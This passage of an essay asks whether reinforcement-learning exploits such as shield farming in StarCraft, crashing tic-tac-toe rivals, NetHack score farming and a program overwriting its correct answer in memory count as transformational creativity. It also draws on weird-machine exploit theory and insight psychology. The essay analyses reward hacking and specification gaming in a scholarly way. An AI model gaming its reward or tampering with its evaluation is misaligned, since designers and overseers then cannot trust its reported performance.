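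A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a task for a reinforcement learner. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and two functions. One gives the probability *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of moving to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The other gives the reward for that move. "Markov" means the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent's policy, π(*a* | *s*), is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. The policy changes as the agent learns.

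Lahikainen and colleagues start from *A closer look at creativity as search*, Ritchie's restatement of Wiggins's framework. In the version they use, a concept belongs to *C* if its acceptability exceeds a threshold α. They consider eleven things that a "concept" might be, including actions, policies and whole learning algorithms, and work out three in detail.

In the simplest mapping, concepts are states, *C* is the whole state space, and *E* is the agent's estimate of the reward it can expect from a state. Aberration then has no counterpart (the last row of the table above), because no action leads out of the state space. The CoastRunners boat was always in some state of the game, so on this mapping no exploit of the game could be aberrant, however strange it looked to the designers.

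To avoid this result, Lahikainen and colleagues suggest a small change, which is to treat *C* as the agent's own model of the state space, which may be incomplete. Nair, Gizzi and Sinapov (2024) use a similar idea in *Creative Problem Solving in Large Language and Vision Models*. They imagine a robot that has to move beans from a jar to a cooker and knows that a spoon can hold beans, but has only a glass. If it discovers that a glass can hold beans too, it has enlarged its conceptual space and can do a task that was impossible for it before.

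This describes resourcefulness well, and it would suit the robot arm that forced open its disabled gripper if the arm's program had a model of what the gripper could do. But what is new to an agent may not be new to its designers. They may already know that a glass can hold beans when the agent discovers it, and the agent may have visited a state thousands of times before it surprises them. To identify an exploit, we would have to use the designers' model of the states instead of the agent's. That would bring back the intended space and the problem that much of it is unwritten.

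In the second mapping, a concept is a transition: a state, an action and the state that follows. Its acceptability is its probability,

*p* = π(*a* | *s*) × *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*),

and its value is the reward. *C* contains the transitions with *p* greater than α, so aberration means experiencing an improbable transition. It is perfect, productive or pointless depending on whether all, some or none of the improbable transitions earn enough reward.

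The simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground illustrates this. Suppose its behaviour is simplified to a choice in one state between taking a step and starting to slide, and the simulator always carries out the chosen action. If α is 0.05 and the robot starts to slide with probability 0.02, then *p* = 0.02 and the first slide is an aberration. Sliding earns a high reward, so training raises its probability, say to 0.98. Sliding now belongs to *C*, and taking a proper step would be an aberration because its probability is only 0.02.

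The mapping therefore describes what is unusual for the agent at a given stage of its training. This helps identify when an exploit first appeared, but not whether the behaviour was unintended, because a well-trained exploit is not aberrant and a lucky escape may be aberrant even if the designers would have applauded it. Lahikainen and colleagues also treat a policy change that alters *C* as a change to the rules of the space. Whether that counts as transformation is a further question.

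The third mapping uses whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and its value is the estimated value of the state where it ends. This suits exploits better in one respect, because often the whole sequence is odd, as with the CoastRunners boat's endless circling, even when no single step is.

However, the product of many probabilities is very small. If each of 100 steps has a probability of 0.9, the trajectory has a probability of about 0.00003, even though the agent took the most likely action every time. With a fixed α, almost any long trajectory would count as aberrant, including a well-run race. The threshold α would have to depend on the trajectory's length, and Lahikainen and colleagues leave the effect of α for later work.

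All three mappings assume that the agent cannot alter the states, the actions, the probabilities or the reward function. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly make a related assumption, that an agent's actions can't affect the specification of its task. This holds for a program in a sealed simulator but not for one that acts in the real world, where the reward function is stored on a computer. The assumption failed when FunSearch changed the correct answer in the computer's memory. If the designers' list of states leaves out the memory, the program reached a situation outside their model. If they add the memory to the list, the program never left the state space. An agent can therefore easily leave the state space its designers had in mind, although it can't leave the real one.

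### Two exploits in StarCraft

A benchmark built on the video game StarCraft II produced exploits both inside and outside the intended space. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* to test whether separate learning agents could cooperate. It leaves out the game's economy and keeps only small battles. A separate agent controls each unit on the learning side and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy using hand-written rules.

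The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default setting gives intermediate rewards for damage and kills as well as a bonus for victory. *SMAClite* (2023), which describes a lighter version of the benchmark, explains the calculation. The program adds up the health and shield points the enemy loses, divides by the enemy's total health and shields plus any bonuses, and multiplies by 20, so the total for a battle should lie between 0 and 20.

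This is correct only if the enemy can lose each point once. But Protoss units have shields that grow back when the unit isn't taking damage. Suppose a single enemy has 100 health points and 50 shield points, and ignore the bonuses. If the agents kill it directly, they earn 20. If they strip its shields five times, letting them regrow in between, and then kill it, they remove 350 points and earn about 47.

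Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to let the Protoss units' shields recover and then damage them again, instead of eliminating the units when they had the chance. The designers could have removed the incentive by subtracting points whenever a shield regrew. A full cycle of damage and recovery would then have earned no net points, as with the potential-based rewards that theorists recommend.

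It is hard to say that these agents left the intended space. Each agent controlled its own unit and fought with ordinary attacks. The designers even wanted units to hold back from attacking in other circumstances. In one of their scenarios, three long-range units face five stronger ones and can win only by retreating, making the enemy give chase, and killing them one after another. The problem with the shield exploit was that it raised the score instead of helping the agents win. *B* is empty under both the designers' rules and the program's, and the only difference is between two versions of *E*.

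In the other exploit, agents won by leaving the area where they controlled their units. Jakob Foerster, another member of the team, recalls that the rewards were going up and the researchers thought training was on track. When they looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control". The game's built-in AI, a fairly competent fighter, then took over the units.

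Dharna and colleagues say that this happened after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster places it in the first experiments, which did not use the intermediate rewards. If Foerster is right, there was probably little wrong with the reward. The published benchmark offers an alternative to its default reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which closely matches the stated aim of winning battles.

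But the task was to find out whether the learning agents could cooperate, and a battle that the built-in AI fights on both sides is not an attempt at it. This exploit therefore lies outside *C* by the designers' rules. It was an aberration that earned a high reward although the designers did not value it.

The designers had anticipated some unwanted help from the game. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back automatically when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the learning side modified units that don't do this, so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. They also let agents attack only within a short range, which made it harder to use a built-in command that sends a unit off to fight distant enemies. The designers didn't want the game to fight for the agents, but the program only partly enforced this rule, and the agents found a way for the game to help that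 the program still allowed.

### Faulty rewards and missing constraints

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from under-constrained environments, and these two exploits are one of each. In Wiggins's terms, a flawed reward has an *E* that differs from the designers', while an under-constrained environment allows more than the designers' *R*. Exploiting a flawed reward may involve no aberration.

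The computer game NetHack is another clear case of a flawed reward. A player has to reach the bottom of a large dungeon, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. This is so difficult that a program rewarded only for success would have nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train programs on the game's score, which also counts monsters killed and gold collected. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over, which is recognizably playing NetHack but not playing it well.

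The division is less clear in practice because Dharna and colleagues classify some cases by how the researchers fixed them. They list the StarCraft case under environments because the StarCraft team stopped the built-in AI from taking over. They say they would have listed it under rewards if the team had instead penalized the agents when the AI took over.

Dharna and colleagues had the same difficulty with two teams of programs that played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiders had a head start and the playground had no edge, so they picked up a wall and kept running, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers fenced the playground and penalized leaving it. Dharna and colleagues admit that this case could have gone in either group.

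Classifying exploits by how they were repaired is sensible for engineers, who want to know what to change, but it makes the category depend on a decision made after the exploit. The StarCraft agents left the battlefield in the same way whatever the team did next. It seems better to ask first whether the behaviour was an attempt at the task, and then whether the score ranked it correctly among attempts. Both questions are about the exploit itself, though the answers will sometimes be uncertain.

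Designers also care about some of their rules much more than others. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a framework for creative reasoning in language models, separates the rules a solver may change from the requirements of the task, which must stay fixed. It accepts a rule change only if the change preserves "the original task and its core difficulty" and opens a meaningfully different set of solutions.

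By this test, the two StarCraft exploits fail for different reasons. The agents that farmed shields did not win when they had the chance, as the task required. The agents that left the battlefield won, but they removed the difficulty the benchmark was meant to measure. The robot arm with the disabled gripper does much better because it met the requirement of moving the box around the table and departed only from the method the researchers expected, which was pushing the box. Its solution was outside the space they had imagined, but perhaps within the one they would have accepted.

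### Weird machines

Computer security has a theory of what happens when a program does something its programmer didn't intend. According to Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?*, the term "weird machine" first appeared in a 2009 talk about how attackers take over software. Dullien later defined it formally in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*.

Dullien starts from the machine that the programmer intended. This is an abstract device with a definite set of states and definite rules for moving between them, though the programmer may never have written them all down. The program's job is to imitate this device on a real computer, which has vastly more states. Dullien sorts the computer's states into three groups:

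- sane states, which represent some state of the intended machine
- transitory states, which the computer passes through on the way from one sane state to another
- weird states, which represent nothing in the intended machine

A programming error or a hardware fault can put the computer into a weird state. The program keeps running, but it now applies instructions the programmer wrote for sane states to a state that makes no sense. This creates a new machine that nobody designed, and an attacker can control it by choosing its inputs. Dullien defines an exploit as a sequence of inputs that makes this machine violate a security requirement. In an earlier talk, Dullien (2011) said that after memory corruption, the space of possible program states "explodes in size".

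Dullien's main example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. When someone sends a stored password, the server returns its secret and deletes the pair. The attacker can flip a single bit of the server's stored data. Dullien wrote two versions of the server. One keeps the pairs in a plain row of memory cells, and Dullien proves that flipping a bit in this version gives the attacker no significant advantage.

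The other version is faster, and each entry also holds the address of the next entry. The attacker stores a few pairs and flips a bit so that one of these addresses is off by one. The server now reads an entry starting from the wrong cell and treats one of the attacker's secrets as a password. When the attacker sends that "password", the server deletes the misread entry, which overwrites another user's password with 12, a value the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends 12 and receives the other user's secret, even though the server has run only its ordinary code, apart from the flipped bit.

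Some of the hide-and-seek programs' later tricks were similar. The simulator let a program apply a force to its own body whether or not it was touching the ground. This was harmless while the seekers stayed on the floor, but then they learned to climb onto a box and surf it to the hiders' shelter by pushing themselves along. The movement rule was the same as before, but nobody had intended it for this situation. Krakovna and colleagues similarly say that the underlying problem with simulator bugs in general is "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug itself.

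Dullien's theory also supports using the designers' rules to define the space. Dullien argues that we can define a software flaw only by considering what the program would have been like without it. The computer does not distinguish sane states from weird ones, so the distinction has to come from the intended machine. Someone who looked only at what the computer allowed would find no flaws in any program, just as the last row of the table contains no aberration.

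Not all weird states are useful to an attacker. Even in the safer version of the server, flipping a bit can produce a state that the intended machine lacks, such as one with the same password stored twice. The attacker gains nothing significant from this state, so from the attacker's point of view it is pointless aberration.

The comparison has limits. Dullien's server is simple enough to specify completely, but nobody has completely specified walking or a fair game of hide-and-seek. Many exploits also involve no weird states. For example, the CoastRunners boat and the agents that farmed shields used their games exactly as the developers had built them.

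Whether a state counts as weird can also depend on whose intended machine we choose. When the StarCraft agents ran out of the field of control, the built-in AI took command of the learners' units, which the benchmark's designers had not intended. But this isn't weird for StarCraft II itself, because the game's developers created the built-in AI to command units.

Weird states are easiest to recognize when the intended machine exists separately from its imitation. In an experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. The agent discovered ways of moving that, in some runs, kept the monsters from shooting at all. Even when a fireball began to form, the agent could extinguish it by moving. Ha and Schmidhuber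 explain that such a policy looks good in the imitation but fails in the real game, usually because it visits states where the imitation is wrong.

This suggests testing a solution by running it in whatever the program was supposed to imitate. The fireball trick fails there, so it depended on the gap between the two spaces. The shield trick would still work in an ordinary game of StarCraft, and a tall tower would fall over in a real field as well as in Sims's simulator, so in those cases the problem is what the designers chose to reward. The test doesn't help when the program imitates nothing that exists independently, as with the hide-and-seek playground. The researchers there had to decide for themselves whether running away forever was a way of playing.

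## Whether breaking the intended rules is transformational creativity

In 1997, Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin ended with a tournament of programs that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Lehman and colleagues report that most students wrote programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was a neural network produced by an evolutionary algorithm. It took in the board and returned the coordinates of its next move, and it won many matches by immediately playing extremely far away. The rival programs expanded their stored copy of the board to include the new mark, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match.

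To see why they crashed, suppose a rival uses one byte to store each cell in a square that stretches from the starting point to the latest mark. The square takes 100 bytes if the mark is ten cells across and ten up, but a trillion bytes if it is a million across and a million up, far more than a student's computer could hold in 1997.

Tic-tac-toe is a better test than CoastRunners of whether an exploit can be transformational in Boden's sense, because its rules are easy to write down.

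### A win with one mark on the board

For Boden, a transformation makes an impossible idea possible. In *Conceptual Spaces and Creative Minds*, a review of Boden's book *The Creative Mind*, Dartnall (2005) quotes her more exact requirement that anyone who calls an idea creative in this sense must "identify the generative principles with respect to which it is impossible". Generative principles are the rules for building every structure in a space from basic elements. In Euclid's geometry, for example, a triangle whose angles don't add up to 180 degrees is impossible.

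The tic-tac-toe example easily meets this requirement. Players take turns marking an empty cell, and the first to get five in a row wins, so every winner should have at least five marks on the board, but the network could win with one. If Kekulé transformed chemistry by proposing a ring where the theory allowed only strings, the network may seem to have transformed tic-tac-toe.

However, it is hard to say which rule the network broke. On an infinite board, a mark a million cells away is legal, though useless for making a row. Under the tournament's rules, a program that crashed also lost the match. Together these rules permit a win with one mark that crashes the opponent. This win violated the assumption that the players would settle each match on the board, which probably nobody had written down. Boden can still count this assumption as part of the space, since she thinks the rules of a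 space are usually largely implicit.

### Was the move there all along?

A critic can reply that the software allowed the far-off move from the start, so the search only explored the existing space rather than transforming it. Boden discusses a general version of this objection, that a computer can do only what it is programmed to do. She accepts this but points out that a program may include rules for changing its own rules, as many evolutionary programs do.

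Pattee and Cariani, two critics she cites, take the objection further. They grant that an evolutionary program can improve a light sensor, but deny that it can evolve the first one unless the programmer has already provided for light. Boden answers with an experiment at the University of Sussex, where Bird and Layzell evolved electronic circuits in real hardware. They were trying to evolve oscillators but got a primitive radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as the order they had set the switches in and a soldering iron left plugged in. Boden concludes that genuine transformations can sometimes happen in AI, at least by accident.

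The radio looks like an exploit, because a circuit that relays a monitor's signal is not really what people mean by an oscillator. So Boden seems willing to call at least one exploit transformational. The tic-tac-toe case is similar because the rivals' memory didn't affect who won until the network played its far-off move. But the circuit responded to the radio signal, whereas the network had no access to its rivals' memory and benefited only when that memory ran out.

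The critic's objection also rules out too much, because a space defined as whatever the software allows leaves no room for either transformation or aberration. Dartnall remarks that *Hamlet* belongs to the space that English grammar defines, but that this does not explain why the play is original. Wiggins makes a related point formally. If the conceptual space contained every possible concept, exploration could reach all of them and transformation would be unnecessary.

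### Changing the rules and changing the technique

Wiggins's distinction between *R*, the rules that define a space, and *T*, a creator's way of searching it, leads to a better objection. R-transformation, such as Kekulé's, changes the rules a community accepts. T-transformation changes only one creator's technique. A student who learns to harmonize like the expert organist has changed *T* but not Bach's style. Wiggins thinks only a change to *R* can amount to a paradigm shift.

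Evolution changed *T* by altering the connections in the tic-tac-toe network, which determine how it chooses moves. Evolution did not change the rules about marks, rows or forfeits, so this was a T-transformation at most.

Lahikainen and colleagues treat every change in a reinforcement learner's policy as a T-transformation, and as a creative one if it leads to new results that are valued enough. By this standard, a network that learns to block a rival's row of four is transformationally creative too. In two of their mappings, a policy change that alters the space also counts as an R-transformation, but learning to block can alter the space as well. If ordinary learning is transformational, calling the crash transformational doesn't distinguish it from ordinary learning.

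Wiggins sets a higher standard when he describes transformation as exploration among rule sets. For example, one rule set might allow only open carbon chains, and another might allow both open and closed ones. An explorer searches among the molecules that one rule set allows, while a transformer searches among the rule sets. A new rule set is valuable if it allows at least one new concept that people value by their existing standards. Kekulé's did, because chemists already wanted theories that explained their data.

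Boden objects that the distinction between exploration and transformation remains, because exploration leaves all the rules of the space unchanged and transformation alters some of them. On either view, transformation requires some rule to change. The framework in *Universe of Thoughts* has a language model do this explicitly, by first generating a new set of rules and then looking for a solution that satisfies them. The tic-tac-toe search skipped the first step, because it generated and scored networks but had no sets of rules to search.

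Wiggins infers that a transformational creator must be "in some sense aware" of the rules it is applying. He accepts that creative behaviour may result from a happy accident, but would put this in a separate category of "serendipitous" creativity. The far-off move would belong in that category at best.

The inference is too quick if awareness means anything like conscious thought. Some of Boden's evolutionary programs change their own rules by random mutation, which they can do without being aware of those rules. To search among rule sets, a program needs a copy of the rules that it can alter, but it may need nothing else. Even this weaker requirement excludes the tic-tac-toe network, which had no such copy. It would not exclude a student who noticed that nobody had required players to settle the match on the board and deliberately programmed the far-off move. The student's moves would be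 identical to the network's, but only the student would have considered a different set of rules.

### A transformation that leads nowhere

Even if the crash transformed the game, it might not be much of an achievement. Wiggins doubts that transformation is always more significant than exploration. One creator may change *R* and add only a single concept *c*, making the new space *C* ∪ {*c*}, while another finds a concept within *C* that nobody else could reach. The crash adds little more than one trick, which stops working once rivals store only the marked cells.

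Boden distinguishes transformed items from transformed styles. In Karl Sims's 1991 program for evolving pictures, a mutation can place one whole image-generating program inside another, so the offspring may look nothing like their parents. But Boden hesitates to say that Sims's program produces new styles, because a style is a pattern that artists sustain and explore, and the next large mutation may destroy whatever pattern has emerged. A tournament in which the first player crashes the second also offers very little to explore, unlike Kekulé's ring model of benzene, which gave chemists years of work.

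### Patching the exploit or redefining the task

Wiggins's responses to aberration are to revise *R*, *T* or both. The people running the tournament can likewise redefine the task, patch the exploit or do some of each.

The designers can patch the tic-tac-toe exploit by revising *T* without changing the rules of the game. The network could play on very distant cells because some of its units had an exponential activation function, which turns moderate signals into enormous coordinates. If its units only allowed moves near the existing marks, the network could never crash a rival this way.

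Most of the patches Dharna and colleagues describe are less direct, because they change the reward or the environment rather than *T*. But Wiggins would revise *T* for the same purpose, to stop the search from producing results that nobody wants.

Redefining the task means revising *R*. Miikkulainen could have announced that the contest was between complete programs, including their handling of memory, and that a crash was a fair defeat. The class could also have chosen a mixed response, allowing players to make their rivals cope with a fairly large board but not with one that no computer could store. That would have expanded *R* a little and restricted the network's search.

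In each case, people make the choice. Since *R* belongs to a community, one member can't revise it alone. If the class had redefined the contest, the class would have transformed the game, and the network's exploit would have been its reason for doing so. Wiggins thinks transformation needs aberrant behaviour to trigger it, unless creators change their rules arbitrarily. An exploit can therefore lead to a transformation without itself being a transformation.

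### Too unusual to see

These arguments all rely on a boundary between what the rules allow and what they forbid. Luke and Cronin (2026), in *Transformation Is All You Need*, do without one. They say that benzene's ring was not invalid to Kekulé, "just too unusual a solution for him to likely see". In their model a creator has a log *L* of known ideas, and a topology, which can be written as

*P*(*r* | *L*),

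the probability of discovering idea *r* given that log. To explore is to search with one topology, and to transform is to replace it with another that makes different ideas easy to reach. Luke and Cronin think people do this all the time, for example when a golf teacher tells a beginner to hold the club like a bird.

*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) also treats the difference between exploration and transformation as a matter of degree. Either a hard constraint or just a bias can keep a search out of a region.

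This approach suits unwritten rules. The students need not have had a rule against opening a million cells away, because the idea may never have occurred to them. The exponential units largely explain why such distant moves were easy for the network to produce. If a unit's output equals its signal, raising the signal from 5 to 15 moves the mark from cell 5 to cell 15. If the output is *e* raised to the power of the signal, the same change moves the mark from about cell 148 to about cell 3.3 million.

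The entry's designer chose those units to give the network a wide range of coordinates. On Luke and Cronin's account, the designer thereby changed the topology before evolution began, without foreseeing the crashes, and evolution then explored the new topology. Networks that played far away became more common as they won, but this only added to the log *L*. It didn't change the topology, which already specifies what a search is likely to find given each log.

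Luke and Cronin also concede that computers may have less use for transformation than people do. If people need it to get around their biases and limited working memory, a program without those limits may not. An evolutionary algorithm isn't biased toward playing near the other marks unless its designer builds that in. The far-off move may seem so striking to us because we would have needed a new way of looking at the game to think of it, even though it was an ordinary step for the algorithm.

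Language models are different because they learn human habits from human writing. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that agents built on these models are capable of exploratory and combinational creativity, but not yet transformational creativity. These agents choose actions that are probable under a model of human language, and usually carry them out with tools that fit people's existing understanding of the task. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from human patterns. Reinforcement learning can do this and is also a common source of exploits, so their argument does not rule out a transformational exploit by a language model trained this way.

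### Whose space changes?

If the tic-tac-toe network did not change any rules, perhaps it changed how people understood the contest. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, classifies the products of artificial evolution by how they compare with an observer's model of the system. Exploratory novelty fits the model, as when a simulated creature evolves longer limbs. Expansive novelty requires a new model built from the same concepts, as when legs appear among creatures that had only slithered. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as when creatures that had only moved on the ground begin to fly. Taylor points out that in such cases the real system has not grown, and the novelty reveals a deficiency in the model.

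This gives a sensible ranking of exploits. The CoastRunners circuit was exploratory, because any adequate description of the game includes steering, targets and points. The falling creatures that Sims bred were arguably expansive, since they crossed the ground in a new way. The tic-tac-toe win was transformational, because nobody can explain it without mentioning computer memory, which doesn't belong in a description of tic-tac-toe.

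Taylor also explains how evolution can cross from one domain to another. A component may have properties in both domains, so selection for one property also introduces the other. A tic-tac-toe move has a position on the board and also requires memory. The far-off move was useless for making a row, but it won the match because of the memory it required.

Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024), in *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, define transformation by its effect on a learner. They imagine a record-shop assistant who tries to work out what a customer means by "grey music" from the songs she names. After a sequence of examples σ, the learner *M* has a hypothesis *M*(σ) about what belongs to the space. A further example *a* is transformative if

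*M*(σ followed by *a*) ≠ *M*(σ).

Suppose a student has watched twenty matches and concluded that every winner makes a row of five. The twenty-first match ends in a crash, and the student gives up that hypothesis, so the match is transformative. The same match may change nothing for a classmate who had already seen a program crash this way. Espírito Santo and colleagues prove that novelty is neither sufficient nor necessary for transformation. A stubborn learner never changes its hypothesis, even when an example is new, and another learner may change its hypothesis when it sees a familiar example. But novelty is necessary for learners who ignore the order and repetition of examples.

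On this definition, the crash clearly transformed something for the student, but perhaps not the space of tic-tac-toe. The student learned that a crash can win a match but could still deny that crashing a rival is a way of playing tic-tac-toe, whereas chemists accepted that benzene really is a ring. The definition also sets no standard of depth or value, so a power cut that ended a match could be transformative too. If we instead treat the evolving population as the learner and its networks as the hypothesis, nearly every generation is transformative, and the same problem arises as with policy changes.

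Schapiro, Black and Varshney (2025), in *Transformational Creativity in Science*, offer a way to measure depth. They represent a scientific field as a graph of constraints, with an arrow from each constraint to any broader one it depends on. Constraints that depend on no others are axioms. A constraint's transformative potential is the number of others that depend on it, directly or indirectly. They prove that the constraint with the most potential is always an axiom, provided that the graph contains anything besides axioms. This is because every other constraint depends on at least one axiom, and that axiom's dependents include the constraint and everything that depends on it.

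Schapiro and colleagues wrote about science, but they expect the theory to suit formal systems best, and tic-tac-toe is one. Three of its constraints concern how a player may win: by the marks on the board, by five marks in a row, and by five marks in a diagonal row. Each depends on the one before it, so they form a small graph in which the first is an axiom with two dependents. The crash violated that axiom, which has the most dependents, so it had as much transformative potential as this small graph allows.

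But the crash did not actually change the game, although it had the potential to. Five in a row in any direction still won, and nobody had to rework the theory of the game. By contrast, when Einstein replaced Newton's axioms about space and time, physicists had to replace the formula for momentum, *mv*, with *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *c* is the speed of light. If the class had accepted crashes as fair wins, the game would have changed much more deeply, because a player who could crash a rival with the first move would have had no reason to make rows.

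## How people solve puzzles by dropping unstated constraints

A person who wanted to win at tic-tac-toe by crashing a rival program would first have to stop assuming that the match must be decided on the board. Psychologists study this kind of step with insight problems, puzzles on which people tend to get stuck before the answer suddenly occurs to them. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), which compares reasoning in people and language models, gives the example of a driver who sees a cow on an unlit road when there is no moon and the headlights are off. This seems impossible until one drops the assumption that it is night, which is not part of the puzzle.

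Many exploits look like answers to riddles of this kind, so the psychology of insight might explain what is creative about them, provided that optimizers find them in a similar way to people. The sense of insight that Halina applied to AlphaGo is different and concerns working through actions before taking them.

### Representational change

The psychologist Stellan Ohlsson proposed in 1992 that people get stuck because of how they first interpret a problem. Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999) turned this into a testable theory in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*. People assume from past experience which moves are allowed and what would count as an answer, and these assumptions limit the solutions they consider. If none of those solutions works, they reach an impasse, where they don't know what to do next. To get any further, they have to represent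 the problem differently.

One way to solve a puzzle is constraint relaxation, which means dropping an unstated and unnecessary assumption that blocks a solution. For example, people normally try to open a door without damaging it, but someone who has to get through a locked door in an emergency may need to drop this constraint and look for an axe instead of a key.

Another way is chunk decomposition, breaking up a pattern that people have learned to see as a unit. Experienced chess players see familiar groups of pieces, but they can still pick out a single bishop because a bishop means something by itself. Knoblich and colleagues call such a group a loose chunk. The Roman numeral X is a tight chunk because its two slanted lines mean nothing separately. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that people would find tight chunks harder to break up. In their view, people relax constraints and break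 up chunks in response to repeated failure. They don't claim that people do either deliberately.

The theory resembles Boden's account of Kekulé, who could not find the structure of benzene among open chains. But constraint relaxation happens in one person's mind and may change nothing for anyone else.

### Matchstick arithmetic

Knoblich and colleagues tested the theory with false equations in Roman numerals, made of matchsticks. The solver has to make the equation true by moving one stick, without throwing any away. People who know school arithmetic bring three constraints to this task:

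- the value constraint: one can't change a number without making up for it elsewhere in the equation
- the operator constraint: one can't simply change a plus, minus or equals sign
- the tautology constraint: an equation should give the result of a calculation, so III = III = III is pointless

Each puzzle can be solved only by dropping at least one of these constraints. Knoblich and colleagues predicted that constraints governing more of the equation would be harder to drop. They therefore expected more difficulty with the tautology constraint, which concerns the form of the whole equation, than with the value constraint, which concerns single numerals.

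In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Hamburg had five minutes for each puzzle. The table shows one example of each type and the median time students took when they first met that type, counting unsolved puzzles as 300 seconds.

| Puzzle | Solution | What the solver must do | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Drop the value constraint | 40 seconds |
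| I = II + II | I = III − II | Drop the value and operator constraints | 155 seconds |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Drop the operator and tautology constraints | 300 seconds |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Drop the value constraint and break up the X | 140 seconds |

The solver fixes VI = VII + I by moving a stick from the seven to the six. Solving III = III + III means turning the upright stick of the plus sign horizontal to make a second equals sign. At least half the students failed to think of this in time. XI = III + III requires dropping only the value constraint, but the solver also has to slide one stick of the X to make a V. This puzzle took more than three times as long as the easy one, so tight chunks seem to be a separate obstacle.

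A later experiment by Knoblich and colleagues provides good evidence, though from small groups, that the hard puzzle was hard because of the tautology constraint and not because turning a stick is unusual. They reversed the puzzle, so that people started with VI = III = III and had to turn the second equals sign into a plus sign. The stick makes the same movement in reverse, but the result is an ordinary equation. All 16 people who began with equations of this form solved that puzzle. Among the 18 who began with ordinary equations, only 61 percent solved the puzzle that ends in a tautology, although they solved 94 percent of the easy ones. The unusual form made little difference to puzzles that required breaking up an X.

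People seem to need to overcome this kind of obstacle only once. When the Hamburg students met a second puzzle like III = III + III, their median time was 10 seconds. However, the experimenters had told them the answer whenever they ran out of time, so this partly measures how well people remember a trick. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, withheld the answers. They gave 189 people five matchstick puzzles each and recorded them thinking aloud. People who got the same type every time improved from about 32 percent correct on the first puzzle to 75 percent on the last, while those who got a different type each time stayed below 40 percent. People again found the tautological type hardest, solving 19 percent of those puzzles compared with 81 percent of the easiest type.

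These results also bear on Campbell's theory of blind variation. Knoblich and colleagues accept that people probably generate one move after another until something works. But that doesn't explain why some moves take people so much longer to generate than others. Explaining this also requires an account of the order in which people try moves, which constraints and chunks provide.

### The nine-dot problem

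The evidence from the best-known insight problem is less favourable to constraint relaxation. The task is to connect nine dots, arranged in a three-by-three square, with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Fewer than 5 percent of people solve it.

If the dots are numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, one solution starts at dot 7 and goes up through 4 and 1 to a point above the square. It then runs diagonally down through 2 and 6 to a point beyond the bottom right corner, back along the bottom row through 9 and 8 to 7, and diagonally through 5 to 3. *Learning Critical Testing Literacy Through Puzzles* (2026), a report on workshops for software testers, describes the problem as a well-known illustration of self-imposed constraints. People often cite the problem as the origin of the phrase "thinking outside the box".

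In a 1981 study by Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba, most people failed to solve the nine-dot problem even after being told that they could draw lines outside the square. Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor, in *Facilitation in variants of the nine-dot problem*, report that cognitive psychologists cite such failures as evidence against the idea that people are simply fixated on the square. Weisberg and Alba instead attributed the difficulty to people's experience of dot-to-dot drawing, in which lines run from one dot to the next. In three experiments for *When insight just won't come*, Chronicle, Ormerod and MacGregor (2001) found that visual hints also helped little.

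James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed a rival explanation in 2001. They think people choose whichever line crosses off the most dots, then check whether they are on course to finish with the lines they have left, and that people fail because poor moves pass this check. Suppose somebody starts at dot 7 and goes round the edge of the square. The first line covers three dots, which leaves six dots for three lines, or two per line. The second and third lines cover two more dots each, so the solver still seems to be on course, with two dots and one line left. Only at the last line does the solver find that the remaining dots are 5 and 8, and that no straight line from dot 9 goes through both.

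When the experimenter drew the first line, more people solved the problem if that line stayed inside the square than if it extended outside. Of the two explanations, the one in which a boundary holds people back predicts the opposite, because a line that extends outside the square gives away the trick.

The rival theory can explain this. If the first line is the diagonal from 3 to 7, the next line can cover dots 4 and 1, leaving four dots for two lines. But from dot 1, a line that stays inside the square covers at most one new dot, so the solver discovers the problem one line earlier and has more reason to try something else.

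On this account, the solver resembles a reinforcement learner with a badly chosen shaping reward. Counting dots leads people away from the solution, much as the targets led the CoastRunners boat away from the finish. An evolutionary algorithm that scored drawings by the number of dots covered might also get stuck at eight dots, even without any assumption about squares.

The theories are compatible, since people can both use a misleading measure of progress and assume an unnecessary constraint. After experiments on another insight problem, Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor concluded that a full account needs both constraints and something that steers people's search towards them. In *Modelling insight*, Banks, Ormerod and colleagues built the progress theory into a computer model of the nine-dot problem, but the model still needed a mechanism for finding moves that its first representation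 did not make available.

Matchstick puzzles seem to be different. When Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich tested people on puzzles that require two moves, success depended strongly on how far people had to change their representation of the puzzle, and hardly at all on whether their rules of thumb helped.

### Who had the constraint?

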